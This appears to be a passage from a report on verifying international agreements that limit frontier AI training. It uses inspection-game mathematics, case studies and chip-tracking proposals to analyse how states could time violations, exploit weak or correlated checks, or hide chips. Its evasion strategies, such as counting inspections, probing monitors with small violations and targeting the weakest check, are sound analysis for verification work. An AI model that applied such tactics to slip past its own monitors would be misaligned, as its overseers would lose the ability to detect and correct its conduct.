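A research ban also gives the verifier people to question. Scher suggests that roughly tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, some of them not yet ready for use, including interviews, resident auditors and AI systems that review a laboratory's code. Whistleblowers may give the earliest warning, since an employee can report a project before it has switched on a chip. If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, and 1 percent may be too high because a state would pick people who are unlikely to talk.

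This source of evidence could shrink. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but this helps only where the verifier has access to the machines. It would have no access to a hidden project, and fewer people would be able to reveal one.

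## Inspection games: choosing the moment to violate

An inspector with fewer inspections than weeks to cover has to leave some weeks unwatched, and the inspected state can wait for one of them. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this contest, in which the inspector chooses when to inspect and the state chooses whether and when to violate. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), researchers first applied such models to arms control between about 1961 and 1968, to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests.

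The earliest known game of this kind that plays out over time comes from RAND. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. Under a test ban these would be earth tremors, any of which might be a secret explosion. The rules are:

- The agreement lasts n periods, and the inspector has m inspections, fewer than n.
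- In each period the inspector decides whether to use an inspection, and at the same moment the state decides whether to violate.
- The state violates at most once. It counts the inspector's visits, so it always knows how many remain.
- An inspection in the period of the violation always exposes it. An inspection in any other period never does.

Under the last rule, a violation faces at most one check, so k is 1 or 0. A state gains 1 if it violates undetected, loses b if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies throughout. In the earlier notation, b is L/G, the ratio of the penalty to the prize.

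### One period of the game

Let w(n, m) be the state's average gain when n periods and m inspections remain. With no inspections left, the state violates safely, so w(n, 0) = 1. If the inspector can cover every remaining period, the state complies, so w(n, n) = 0. In between, the state's payoffs in the current period are:

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | w(n−1, m−1) | −b |
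| Inspector does not inspect | w(n−1, m) | 1 |

The left column contains the state's prospects for the rest of the game, which are better if the inspector has just used up a visit.

Neither side can afford to be predictable. If the state knew that an inspection was coming, it would comply. But an inspector who expects compliance prefers to save the visit, and a state that expects no visit will violate, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect after all. Both sides therefore choose at random, each with odds that leave the other nothing to gain from switching. The inspector's probability p solves

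1 − p − pb = p × w(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p) × w(n−1, m)

where the left side is what the state expects from violating now and the right side is what it expects from waiting.

### Four periods and two inspections

Take n = 4, m = 2 and b = 1, so the penalty equals the prize. We solve the game from the end. With two periods and one inspection left, violating now is worth 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because the state gets a free period if the inspector uses the visit now and nothing otherwise. These are equal at p = 1/3, and w(2, 1) is also 1/3. The same calculation gives the other rows:

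| Periods left | Inspections left | Chance of inspecting now | State's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4/11 | 3/11 |

In the last row, if the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p, the state expects 1 − 2p from violating then and p/2 + (1 − p)/7 from waiting. The inspector sets p to 4/11, which makes the two equal, and the state gains 3/11 of the prize on average. If the inspector's payoffs are the opposite of the state's, the state violates in the first period with probability 5/33, or about 15 percent.

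Dresher solved the game for b = 1. *Recursive Inspection Games*, by the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel, has a general formula:

w(n, m) = C(n−1, m) / s(n, m)

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. In the example the numerator is C(3, 2) = 3 and the denominator is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. The probability of inspecting now is s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m), or 4/11.

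The formula is easier to understand if we multiply these probabilities to find how often each pair of periods receives the two inspections. For instance, the inspector skips the first period with probability 7/11 and then the second with probability 4/7, so the inspections fall in periods 3 and 4 with probability 4/11.

| Periods inspected | Probability if b = 1 | Probability if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
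| 1 and 2 | 1/11 | 1/146 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/11 | 1/146 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/11 | 1/146 |
| 1 and 4 | 2/11 | 11/146 |
| 2 and 4 | 2/11 | 11/146 |
| 3 and 4 | 4/11 | 121/146 |

The first three schedules, C(3, 2) = 3 in all, leave the last period free. Each has probability 1/s, so the inspector runs out of inspections before the end with probability 3/s, which equals the state's average gain. The state can do no better than wait for this to happen before violating, and doing so carries no risk.

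The second column shows the effect of a heavy penalty. When the penalty is ten times the prize, a small risk of inspection is enough to keep the state waiting in the early periods, so the inspector saves both visits for the last two periods 83 percent of the time. The state's gain drops from 3/11 to 3/146, about 2 percent of the prize. It can't drop to zero, because an inspector who always saved both visits would leave the first two periods open. The inspector therefore has to use visits early some of the time, and will sometimes run out before the last period.

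Allowing the state a second violation in the original game, with b = 1, raises its gain only from 3/11 to 4/11. The state needs two uninspected periods to use the second violation, and only the schedule that covers periods 1 and 2 leaves two at the end. Allowing a third adds nothing, because a state that violated in three of the four periods would certainly be inspected during at least one of them.

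The state has an advantage only because it can count the visits. If it couldn't see them, the inspector could inspect each period with probability 1/2, and a violation would gain the state nothing on average. This is one reason to keep a sample secret until after the state has acted.

### What a longer agreement changes

Some states may be unable to wait indefinitely or to give up the violation. A government might have a finished plan that loses its value when the agreement expires, and consider the prize worth any penalty. If the state has to violate once, the inspector catches it with probability m/n, as Ferguson and Melolidakis show in *On the Inspection Game*, where the two sides are a customs inspector and a smuggler.

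Neither side can improve on a probability of m/n that an inspection falls on the day the smuggler acts. The smuggler can guarantee this probability by picking one of the n days at random, whatever the inspector does. If the inspector makes every schedule of m inspections equally likely, the smuggler gains nothing by counting past visits. For example, with two inspections in four days, the chance of an inspection on the first day is 1/2. On the second day it is 1/3 if the inspector came on the first and 2/3 if not. These average 1/2, so waiting a day doesn't lower the smuggler's risk on average.

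Ten inspections in 100 periods give a 10 percent chance of catching a violator who acts once, and so do 100 inspections in 1,000 periods. If the agreement lasts 1,000 periods but the number of inspections stays at ten, the chance falls to 1 percent.

The same m/n applies to a state that loses nothing if caught, as in Iklé's case of mere restoration. For such a state, b = 0, and von Stengel's formula gives an average gain of 1 − m/n.

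A state behaves differently if it can choose to comply and has something to lose. The next table shows the average gain, as a share of the prize, when the inspector can cover half the periods.

| Periods | Inspections | Prize a tenth of the penalty | Prize equal to the penalty | Prize ten times the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.1% | 27% | 47% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.05% | 20% | 46% |
| 26 | 13 | under 0.001% | 13% | 45% |

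A longer agreement helps the verifier a great deal in the first of the three prize columns and hardly at all in the last. The difference depends on m/n, the share of periods that the inspector can cover. If m/n is at least G/(G + L), the state's gain shrinks towards zero as the agreement gets longer, though slowly when the two are equal. If m/n is lower, the gain levels off at 1 − (m/n)(1 + b), which is 45 percent in the last column. The same threshold applies to deterring a single violation that is detected with probability m/n.

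The bottom row fits the 70-day training run. Five years contain 26 periods of 70 days. Suppose that the verifier can make weekly checks in only 13 of them, and that the run fits exactly into one period. The verifier is almost certain to expose the run if it checks during that period. But the state chooses the period, and if the prize is ten times the penalty, it can expect to gain 45 percent of the prize. To deter the run, the verifier needs a detection probability of G/(G + L), which is 91 percent here, so it has to cover 24 of the 26 periods. If it covers only 23, the state still expects to gain 3 percent of the prize.

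The risk of a violation going undetected also depends on how inspections are allotted. Suppose the agreement allows two inspections in every four quarters, and the inspector restarts the schedule from the worked example each year. The inspections run out before the last quarter with probability 3/11 in any one year. Over five years, this has an 80 percent chance of happening at least once, and a state that needs only one opening can wait for it. If the inspector could instead spread ten inspections freely over the twenty quarters, the best schedule would use them up before the final quarter only 15 percent of the time. An annual quota may prevent neglect in later years, but it gives a patient state five final quarters to exploit instead of one.

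### Thefts that add up to a bomb

In Dresher's game, the state wants to violate once without being caught. In von Stengel's extension, it may violate several times for different rewards, as when it steals the material for a bomb a little at a time. It keeps each reward even if the inspector catches it later, and the game ends the first time it is caught.

With four periods, two inspections and b = 1, a first theft worth r₁ and a second worth r₂ give the state an average gain of (3r₁ + r₂)/11. If the first theft is worth 1 and the second, which completes the bomb, is worth 10, the state gains about 1.2 on average, whereas a single theft worth 11 would bring it 3. The gain is smaller because the state now needs two uninspected periods to get most of the reward.

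The inspector in this game usually doesn't know how much the state has already stolen, but doesn't need to. The best probability of inspecting at every stage is s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m), which depends only on the periods left, the inspections left and b. With the same periods and inspections left, it is the same for a state one theft short of a bomb as for one that has just begun. If the state has already finished, the inspector's choices no longer make any difference, so the inspector can proceed as if a theft were still to come.

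This result requires the penalty for each theft to be proportional to the reward it would have brought. The ratio of penalty to reward is then the same at every stage, so the same probability of inspection deters the state each time. Von Stengel proves that no other penalty rule has this effect, though he says he has not found an intuitive explanation that covers every number of inspections.

Proportional penalties seem unrealistic for a real treaty. Other governments that catch a state stealing its first batch of plutonium will infer what the batch is for, and will probably respond about as severely as they would to the last. Suppose the penalty is 10 for any theft the inspector discovers, and two periods and one inspection remain. If the next theft is worth 1, the inspector should inspect now with probability 1/12. If the next theft completes the bomb and is worth 10, the probability should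 be 1/3. An inspector who doesn't know which theft comes next has to use a single probability, which will be wrong in at least one of the cases.

An inspector facing a habitual violator may need to inspect much sooner than one facing a single violation. Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine someone who must dispose of a truckload of toxic waste on each of 20 days. Legal disposal costs half as much as being caught dumping the waste in the river, and the inspector has enough staff to watch the river on only one day. The inspector's best plan is to watch on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with 20 periods, one inspection and b = 1, the probability of inspecting in the first period is only 1/21.

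The difference comes from what the violator gives up by acting. Dumping a truckload today doesn't prevent the dumper from dumping another tomorrow, so only today's risk can restrain him, and that risk has to be 1/2 to match the cost of disposing of the waste legally. A state that will violate only once uses up its opportunity when it acts, so it is willing to wait if later periods look promising, which lets the inspector hold the visit back. In Ferguson and Melolidakis's game, the dumper also keeps dumping after he is caught. They consider von Stengel's rule, under which the first detection ends the game, a better model of arms control.

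### Announcing the odds

In the games described so far, the state sometimes violates while the inspector still has visits left, and Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, conclude that no inspection strategy can deter it completely. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce in advance how likely it is to inspect, but the state can't announce how likely it is to violate, because it has already promised to comply.

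Under inspector leadership, the inspector commits itself to von Stengel's probabilities and decides on each visit with a device the state can verify, such as a roulette wheel. The state then expects to do equally well by violating now or by waiting. Because a very slightly higher chance of inspection would make compliance strictly better, game theorists assume that the state complies as long as inspections remain.

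The wheel matters because the inspector has a reason to ignore it. Once the state is sure to comply in the current period, the inspector would do better to skip the visit and save it for later. A state that suspects this would no longer believe the announced odds, so merely promising to inspect at random brings little benefit. The inspector must carry out any inspection the wheel selects.

The example with four periods shows how much the inspector can gain. A violation that the inspector exposes is still unwelcome to it, because the agreement has failed to prevent the act. Suppose that an exposed violation costs the inspector half as much as an undetected one. Without an announcement, the results are:

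| | No announcement | Announced odds |
|---|---|---|
| State violates and escapes | 56% | 27% |
| Inspector catches the state | 29% | 0% |
| State complies throughout | 15% | 73% |
| Inspector's average loss | 0.71 | 0.27 |

Without the announcement, the state violates so often because it has to keep the inspector willing to use a visit, and an inspector who gains less from catching a violator needs more violations to make a visit worthwhile. The inspection probabilities and the state's average gain of 3/11 are the same in both columns, so only the inspector benefits from the announcement.

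In the remaining 27 percent of cases, the inspections run out. The state can see that nobody will come again, so it violates without risk. The inspector's record will show two visits and no violation whether or not the state then broke the agreement, so inspectors can't use it to learn what happened in the only period in which the state intended to cheat. One period without inspections at the end may be tolerable if a violation matters only when repeated, but it is enough for a forbidden training run.

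Von Stengel mentions a variation that avoids this ending. A treaty could set a frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number and let a public random device decide in each period whether an inspection occurs. If each of the four periods carries a 50 percent chance of inspection, the verifier still makes two visits on average. But the inspections never run out, so the state learns nothing by counting them. With b = 1, the state's expected gain from a violation is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in every period, so its advantage of 3/11 disappears.

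The drawback is that the number of visits is uncertain. In four periods, the device would call for more than two visits 31 percent of the time. Over 26 periods at the same frequency, it would call for 13 on average, and a reserve of four more would be enough 96 percent of the time. A treaty that caps the total without such a reserve brings back the free period at the end. A steady frequency also has to be at least G/(G + L) to work.

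### Inspections that miss, and false alarms

Dresher and von Stengel both assume that an inspection never fails. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game for inspections that detect a violation with probability ε. If the state violates in an inspected period, it gains 1 with probability 1 − ε and loses b with probability ε, so the penalty it faces on average is

εb − (1 − ε)

As long as the average penalty is positive, the earlier solution holds with it in place of b. In the four-period game with a penalty ten times the prize and ε = 0.5, the average penalty is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the state's gain rises from 2.1 to 6.8 percent of the prize.

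The solution changes abruptly if the average penalty is negative, which happens when ε is less than G/(G + L). An inspection then can't deter a violation even if the state knows it is coming. The state is certain to violate and is equally likely to do so in each period, and the inspector can do no better than inspect with probability m/n in each period. With four periods, two inspections, ε = 0.5 and a prize ten times the penalty, the inspector catches the state 25 percent of the time, and the state's average gain is 72.5 percent of the prize.

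So the verifier needs to inspect enough periods, with a good enough check each time. If a single inspection's detection probability is below G/(G + L), better timing of visits can't compensate, but several independent checks in the same period can, as in the case of the training run.

False alarms complicate the game further because they harm states that comply. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, argue that a state will still comply under reasonable assumptions if the inspector announces its procedures first. But Avenhaus and Krieger find a case in which inspecting too much encourages a violation. Suppose the inspector comes in every period, detects violations 90 percent of the time, and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Let the prize, the penalty and the loss from a false alarm all be 1. A violation is worth 0.1 − 0.9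 = −0.8 to the state, while complying loses it 0.05 per period on average, or 0.85 over 17 periods. A state that expects to stay in the agreement for 17 periods or more would therefore rather violate at once.

This conclusion depends on their assumption that false alarms no longer harm the state once it has violated. A real state in this position would more likely withdraw from the agreement or demand an inspection method with fewer errors. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game with both kinds of error for any number of periods but only one inspection, and they consider a general solution for several inspections infeasible.

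The games also assume that evidence of a violation vanishes at the end of the period in which it occurs. This assumption fits a truck crossing a border at night, but not a training run that leaves lasting traces on the chips. A single thorough inspection in the last period could expose such a run from any earlier period, though perhaps too late for other states to respond. Lasting evidence therefore makes running out of inspections less dangerous, provided that the final inspection comes after the last moment when a violation would still be worthwhile.

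## Cheating where no check will fall

Traces on a chip can expose a violation only if an inspector examines that chip. A state that knows which chips, sites or weeks the inspectors neglect can confine its violation to those, and its risk of being caught may then be far below the verifier's average detection rate.

Suppose a state could break an agreement by either of two routes. Each check on route A has a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation there, while each check on route B has a 10 percent chance. The verifier can make ten independent checks in all.

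| Checks on A and B | Detection on A | Detection on B | Average | Risk on the safer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 99.9% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 and 5 | 97% | 41% | 69% | 41% |
| 2 and 8 | 75% | 57% | 66% | 57% |

The even split has the highest average risk of detection of the three, so it would work best against a state that chose its route by tossing a coin. But a state that picks the safer route faces only a 41 percent risk under that split. If it would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, it will cheat under the even split but would be deterred by the split in the last row.

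A verifier that tests its methods by staging mock violations at randomly chosen sites might find nine out of ten. That average can overstate its chance of catching a real violator, who would look for a site where the verifier is likely to miss the violation.

### The weakest part of a regime

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies this reasoning to rules on large-scale AI. It divides the verifier's work into four claims to confirm:

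1. The computing jobs that the state declares took place as it describes them.
2. Those jobs obey the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. The state has no large undeclared collection of chips that it could use for a violation.

If all four claims are true, the state can't have broken the rules on a large scale. The state can hide a violation by deceiving the verifier about only one of them, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates a regime by its weakest part.

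Suppose the four probabilities are 95, 90, 90 and 40 percent. They average 79 percent, but a state that builds a secret data centre faces a 40 percent chance of detection, which deters gains of up to two-thirds of the loss. Raising the 95 percent to 99 would change nothing for that state, while raising the 40 percent to 60 would deter gains of up to 1.5 times the loss.

The argument assumes that the state chooses a route only by its risk of detection, but it may accept a higher risk to avoid a higher cost. Suppose the state gains 20 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. A secret site that carries a 40 percent risk and costs 7 to build is then worth 1 on average. Misusing declared chips at a 60 percent risk and no extra cost is worth 2, so the state would choose the route where the verifier is more likely to catch it.

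The state also has to know which part is weakest. A state that could only guess would face the average detection probability of 79 percent. Keeping inspection methods secret can therefore help the verifier, but it helps least with hidden sites, because the state knows more about those than the verifier does.

A state might also split a violation into parts. If the agreement forbids unapproved jobs on more than 10,000 chips, a state could use 6,000 unaccounted chips in its declared data centres and another 6,000 at a secret one. A verifier that checks each place for more than 10,000 would find no violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a buffer, such as looking for half the forbidden amount in each place, because any violation above 10,000 chips must exceed 5,000 in at least one of them. If the verifier splits each half of its work in two again, as the four claims do,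 the threshold falls to a quarter. Lower thresholds require more sampling, since smaller violations are harder to find.

Dividing a violation can also backfire, because the state then has to escape detection in every part.

### When the violator knows the timetable

One way a state can avoid the checks is to predict when they will fall. Suppose an agreement lasts 260 weeks and the verifier can examine what happened in 26 of them. If the verifier announces those weeks in advance, the state can commit a one-week violation in any other week and face no check, even though the verifier examines 10 percent of the weeks.

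The remedy is to record activity all the time and choose afterwards which records to examine. When the state acts, the verifier has not yet decided which weeks' records to examine, so every week carries the same 10 percent risk. Choosing when to cheat is more complicated if the violation lasts longer than a week. The table gives the risk to a state that picks the safest time, assuming that the records of any week in which the violation took place would reveal it.

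| Weeks examined | One-week violation | 63-day run | 70-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth week, known in advance | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 26 random weeks, chosen afterwards | 10% | 62% | 66% |
| One random week from each block of ten, chosen afterwards | 10% | at least 70% | at least 75% |

If the verifier examines every tenth week, it is certain to catch a 70-day run, because any ten consecutive weeks include an examined one. But a state that can finish in nine weeks can fit its run between two examined weeks. If the verifier instead waits until each ten-week block has ended and then picks one of its weeks at random, the state can't plan around a known gap, though a 70-day run is no longer certain to be caught.

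Shavit's design for AI chips applies the same principle twice. First, each chip copies its weights at random times, so the owner can't swap in fake weights beforehand. At Shavit's rate of 0.1 copies a day, the chance of a copy in any given hour is about 0.4 percent, however long ago the last one was. Counting past copies therefore doesn't help the owner predict the next one, whereas a state in Dresher's game can count inspections and wait for them to run out. Later, the inspector picks at random which chips to examine.

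Shavit requires the owner to commit to its transcript of a run before learning how the verifier will test it. The verifier can then keep some of its tests secret, much as the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods. He also suggests that chips record a fingerprint of the planned data and settings when training starts. The owner can't yet know what the weights will be when the software copies them, so it can't prepare a false history that ends with those weights. He doesn't see an obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, where the data don't exist until the run is under way.

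All of this depends on the recording being complete. A chip that records only when inspectors are expected would miss cheating at other times, so inspectors would need proof from the chips that the recording software was running all along.

Satellites are an older example of predictable checks, because they follow known orbits. In 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, and the United States pressed India not to go ahead. When India prepared again in 1998, its scientists, by most accounts, knew roughly when satellites would pass overhead and planned the visible work around them. The United States did not foresee India's tests that May. American analysts also had not expected India to test, so the predictable orbits may be only part of the explanation.

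### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

A police experiment in Rajasthan isolated the effect of predictability better than a single case can. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested two ways of placing checkpoints during a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations, chosen at random, then held checkpoints only at the best place. Others moved them among the three places on random days, and a control group ran no campaign.

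The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, for one to three months. In the main phase, 123 of 183 police stations received the programme, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials. The pilot had covered another 40 stations.

During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent across all stations with checkpoints. (The abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone, but the text gives them for both kinds together.) Most of the improvement came from stations with rotating checkpoints, where night-time accidents fell by 35 percent and deaths by 36 percent. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

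The arrests suggest why fixed checkpoints did so little. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as they checked the same place more often, but not when they rotated the checkpoints. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that drivers near a fixed checkpoint took another road, while those facing rotating ones had no attractive alternative.

One result suggests that drivers didn't simply move to unguarded roads. After the campaign, police held one last checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. In areas with fixed checkpoints, police had never checked that place before, yet they caught 32 percent fewer drunk drivers there than in the control group. In areas with rotating checkpoints, the drop was 63 percent. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met police on one road assumed that others were risky too. The effect in the fixed areas lasted only 39 days, and only 60 percent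 of stations carried out the last check. Still, the result indicates that violators who don't know where the checks are may avoid places that nobody is checking.

A state is harder to fool in this way. The drivers learned about the police gradually, by driving, and usually risked a fine of about $50. A government considering one large violation can study the inspections of its own sites for years before it acts, so it may begin with the knowledge the drivers had to acquire. The trial's averages are therefore a poor guide to how often such a government would find a gap.

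### Sites and chips that nobody has declared

Random selection works only on items the verifier knows about. If a violation takes place at a site missing from the verifier's list, no sample drawn from that list can include it.

Iraq exposed this weakness in nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections of their civilian facilities. Inspectors concentrated on the sites and materials each state declared, and they largely missed an extensive secret nuclear programme in Iraq that other countries discovered in 1991. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that the case revealed loopholes such as undeclared sites and purchases abroad. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s raised similar doubts about whether state declarations were complete.

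The IAEA's response was the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader powers in states that consent to it. A state that plans to hide something can refuse, though refusing may raise suspicion. Even with the protocol, the IAEA depends on outside help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own work. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often secret programmes escape detection, because the undetected ones are missing from the record.

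In the running example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 70-day run takes place wholly outside the stock of chips that inspectors sample. Even perfect checks would then catch it at most 90 percent of the time.

| Checks on the 70-day run | q | Largest G/L deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Ten checks, run certain to be in the inspected stock | 99.9% | 1,023 |
| Ten checks, 10% chance that the run is outside it | 89.9% | 8.9 |
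| Twenty checks, same chance | 90.0% | 9.0 |
| Ten checks, plus a 40% chance of finding a run outside the stock | 93.9% | 15 |

Doubling the number of checks on declared chips adds almost no deterrence, while a modest chance of finding a hidden run adds much more. Delay also matters less when chips can be hidden. If only six of the ten checks come in time for other states to respond, the largest deterrable gain falls from 8.9 to 7.8 times the loss, compared with a fall from 1,023 to 63 times the loss without hidden chips.

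These values of q are the verifier's estimates, but the state knows whether it has hidden chips. If the 10 percent reflects the verifier's doubt about this, then out of ten such states, nine face a 99.9 percent risk of detection and one faces none. The 90 percent is an average over the ten, and the state with hidden chips is the one that will cheat. Only methods that search for hidden activity can deter it. In the last row of the table, these methods give it a 40 percent risk of detection, which is enough to deter cheating when the gain is up to two-thirds of the loss.

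### Closing the list

A state without a hidden site has to create one, and each step may expose it. It needs to obtain the chips, house and power them, and find people who will keep quiet. A violator that can choose among alternatives faces only the risk at the regime's weakest part, but this state has to get through every step, so the risks accumulate. If the three steps carry independent risks of 50, 20 and 30 percent, the state has a 72 percent chance of exposure. The total can be lower if the detection methods share a fault.

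The verifier can therefore concentrate on a step that every route to a weapon includes. Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear monitoring has long focused on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, which requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions. A state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, but it cannot build one without this material.

Chips have a similar role in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and better distributed training methods will let several small ones share a training run that would otherwise need a large one. Chips come from few suppliers. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make sufficiently advanced ones. He proposes monitoring these factories and listing every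 chip in a directory of owners, which holders would update when they sell a chip or one breaks. If chips went missing in transit, the last holder would be responsible.

A directory of chips lets inspectors detect a hidden site without locating it. The 70-day run uses 21,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but about 4,000 could do the same computation in a year. Suppose a state with 100,000 listed chips moves 4,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 57 listed chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 90 percent chance of requesting at least one that the state can't produce at its declared sites. Inspectors would have to give little notice, because the state might otherwise bring a requested chip back in time.

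Chips that never entered the directory are a harder problem, and the directory would need to be very accurate. An estimate quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put Nvidia's expected H100 shipments in 2024 at 1.5 to 2 million. A stock of 4,000 chips is less than 0.3 percent of that, so a 1 percent error in the count could hide several such stocks.

Other measures don't depend on a complete list. The same report suggests chips or servers that refuse to run unapproved jobs wherever they are, which would make a hidden site useless. This would require tamper protection that states could trust, which does not yet exist, and it would give whoever controls the approvals power over other countries' computers. Inspectors could also examine data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants.

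Chips sold before monitoring began would remain outside the system unless governments could trace them. Shavit acknowledges that these chips limit how small a training run his design can reliably detect. He would also exempt some newer chips, because the software can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that a state allows the verifier to monitor, and he suggests pressing states to include a larger share over time.

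Even a small number of unmonitored chips can matter if the limit on training is low. Two thousand H100s could perform 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, about half of what the 70-day run needs. They would pass the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose in less than six days.

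## When checks fail together

The figure of 1 in 1,024 for the 70-day training run holds only if the ten weekly checks are independent, and real checks often fail for the same reason. If the state has found a way to disguise its power use, or the software that records fingerprints has a bug, the same problem will still be there a week later.

Suppose every check has the same detection probability p, but the verifier doesn't know what p is. Its method is equally likely to work well against this state (p = 0.9) or hardly at all (p = 0.1). One check then exposes the run half the time on average, as before. Ten checks almost never all miss if the method works well, but if it doesn't, they all miss with probability 0.9^10, or 35 percent. On average, all ten miss 17 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for ten independent checks that each have a 50 percent chance of detection.

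Uncertainty about a shared p never helps the verifier. Let x = 1 − p be the chance that one check misses, and let m be its average. The curve x^k never falls below its tangent at m, so x^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(x − m). Averaging both sides removes the last term, because x − m averages zero, and leaves

average of (1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − average p)^k

The two sides are equal if there is only one check or if p is known exactly. So the verifier's loss comes entirely from relying on repeated checks.

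These averages describe the risk of detection for a state that knows no more about p than the verifier does. In the example, that state faces an 83 percent risk over ten checks, which deters a gain of up to 4.7 times the loss. A state that has tried the verifier's methods on its own machines and knows that p is 0.1 faces a 65 percent risk, which deters a gain of only up to 1.9 times the loss.

### What correlation costs

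The beta-binomial model lets p take any value between 0 and 1. A number ρ (rho) sets how widely p varies, and it is also the correlation between the results of any two checks. It is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For an average p of 0.5, let a = (1 − ρ)/(2ρ). After j misses in a row, the next check misses with probability

(a + j)/(2a + j)

At ρ = 1/3, a is 1 and every value of p is equally likely. The chance that all ten checks miss is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, which cancels to 1/11.

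| ρ | Chance that all ten checks miss | Largest G/L deterred | Checks needed to deter G/L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,023 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 79 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 25 | 23 |
| 1/3 | 9.1% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 4.7 | about 3,250 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, cuts the largest deterrable gain by more than nine-tenths. At ρ = 1/3, k checks all miss with probability 1/(k + 1), so they deter a gain of up to k times the loss. Each extra check adds one to that limit, whereas an extra independent check roughly doubles it. If only six of the ten weekly checks come in time for other states to respond, the limit is 6 times the loss, compared with 63 times if the checks were independent.

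Adding a check that fails for different reasons helps much more than adding another of the same kind. At ρ = 1/3, ten more checks of the same kind would lower the chance of a miss from 1 in 11 to 1 in 21. A single check by an unrelated method, also with a 50 percent chance of detection, would lower it from 1 in 11 to 1 in 22.

A simpler model fits a fault that defeats the checks completely. Suppose that with probability c the state has a trick that beats every check, such as a way to forge fingerprints, and that the checks are otherwise independent. All k of them miss with probability

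c + (1 − c)(1 − ε)^k

More checks shrink the second term but not c, so q can't exceed 1 − c. If c is 5 percent, ten checks deter a gain of up to 18.6 times the loss, and no number of checks can deter a gain of more than 19 times the loss. To deter a gain of 100 times the loss, the verifier has to be about 99 percent sure that no such trick exists. Hidden chips limit q in the same way, as the previous section showed.

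The two models lead to different advice. If p is low but not zero, a verifier that keeps checking will eventually succeed. If a trick makes p exactly zero, the verifier should stop after the first few checks of the same kind and spend the money on looking for the trick or on a different method. A verifier that has never caught anyone may not be able to tell which situation it is in.

### What a state learns by escaping

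When checks are correlated, a state that escapes ten of them has evidence that the verifier's method is weak and that it is more likely to escape the eleventh, which would not be true if the checks were independent. At ρ = 1/3, a state that has cheated through ten checks unnoticed has an 11/12 chance of escaping the next one, up from 1/2 at the start. Its chance of escaping ten more is 11/21, or 52 percent, up from 9 percent for the first ten. The largest gain that the next ten checks can deter is therefore 0.9 times the loss, down from 10 times for the first ten.

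A state can therefore use a small violation to find out whether a large one is safe. Suppose the large violation gains 5 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the verifier exposes it. At ρ = 1/3, the state has a 1 in 11 chance of escaping ten checks, so the large violation is worth 5/11 − 10/11 = −0.45 on average and the state is deterred. Now suppose the state first runs a small forbidden job past five of the same checks and gives up if they expose it. The state has a 1 in 6 chance of escaping all five. If it does, its chance of escaping the ten checks on the large violation rises to 37.5 percent, and the large violation is worth 1.25 on average. The small job is worth trying if its penalty is less than a quarter of the penalty for the large violation.

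Governments are usually more lenient about small violations, especially ones that could be clerical errors, so this condition may be easy to meet. This is a reason to respond to them more severely than their direct effects would justify.

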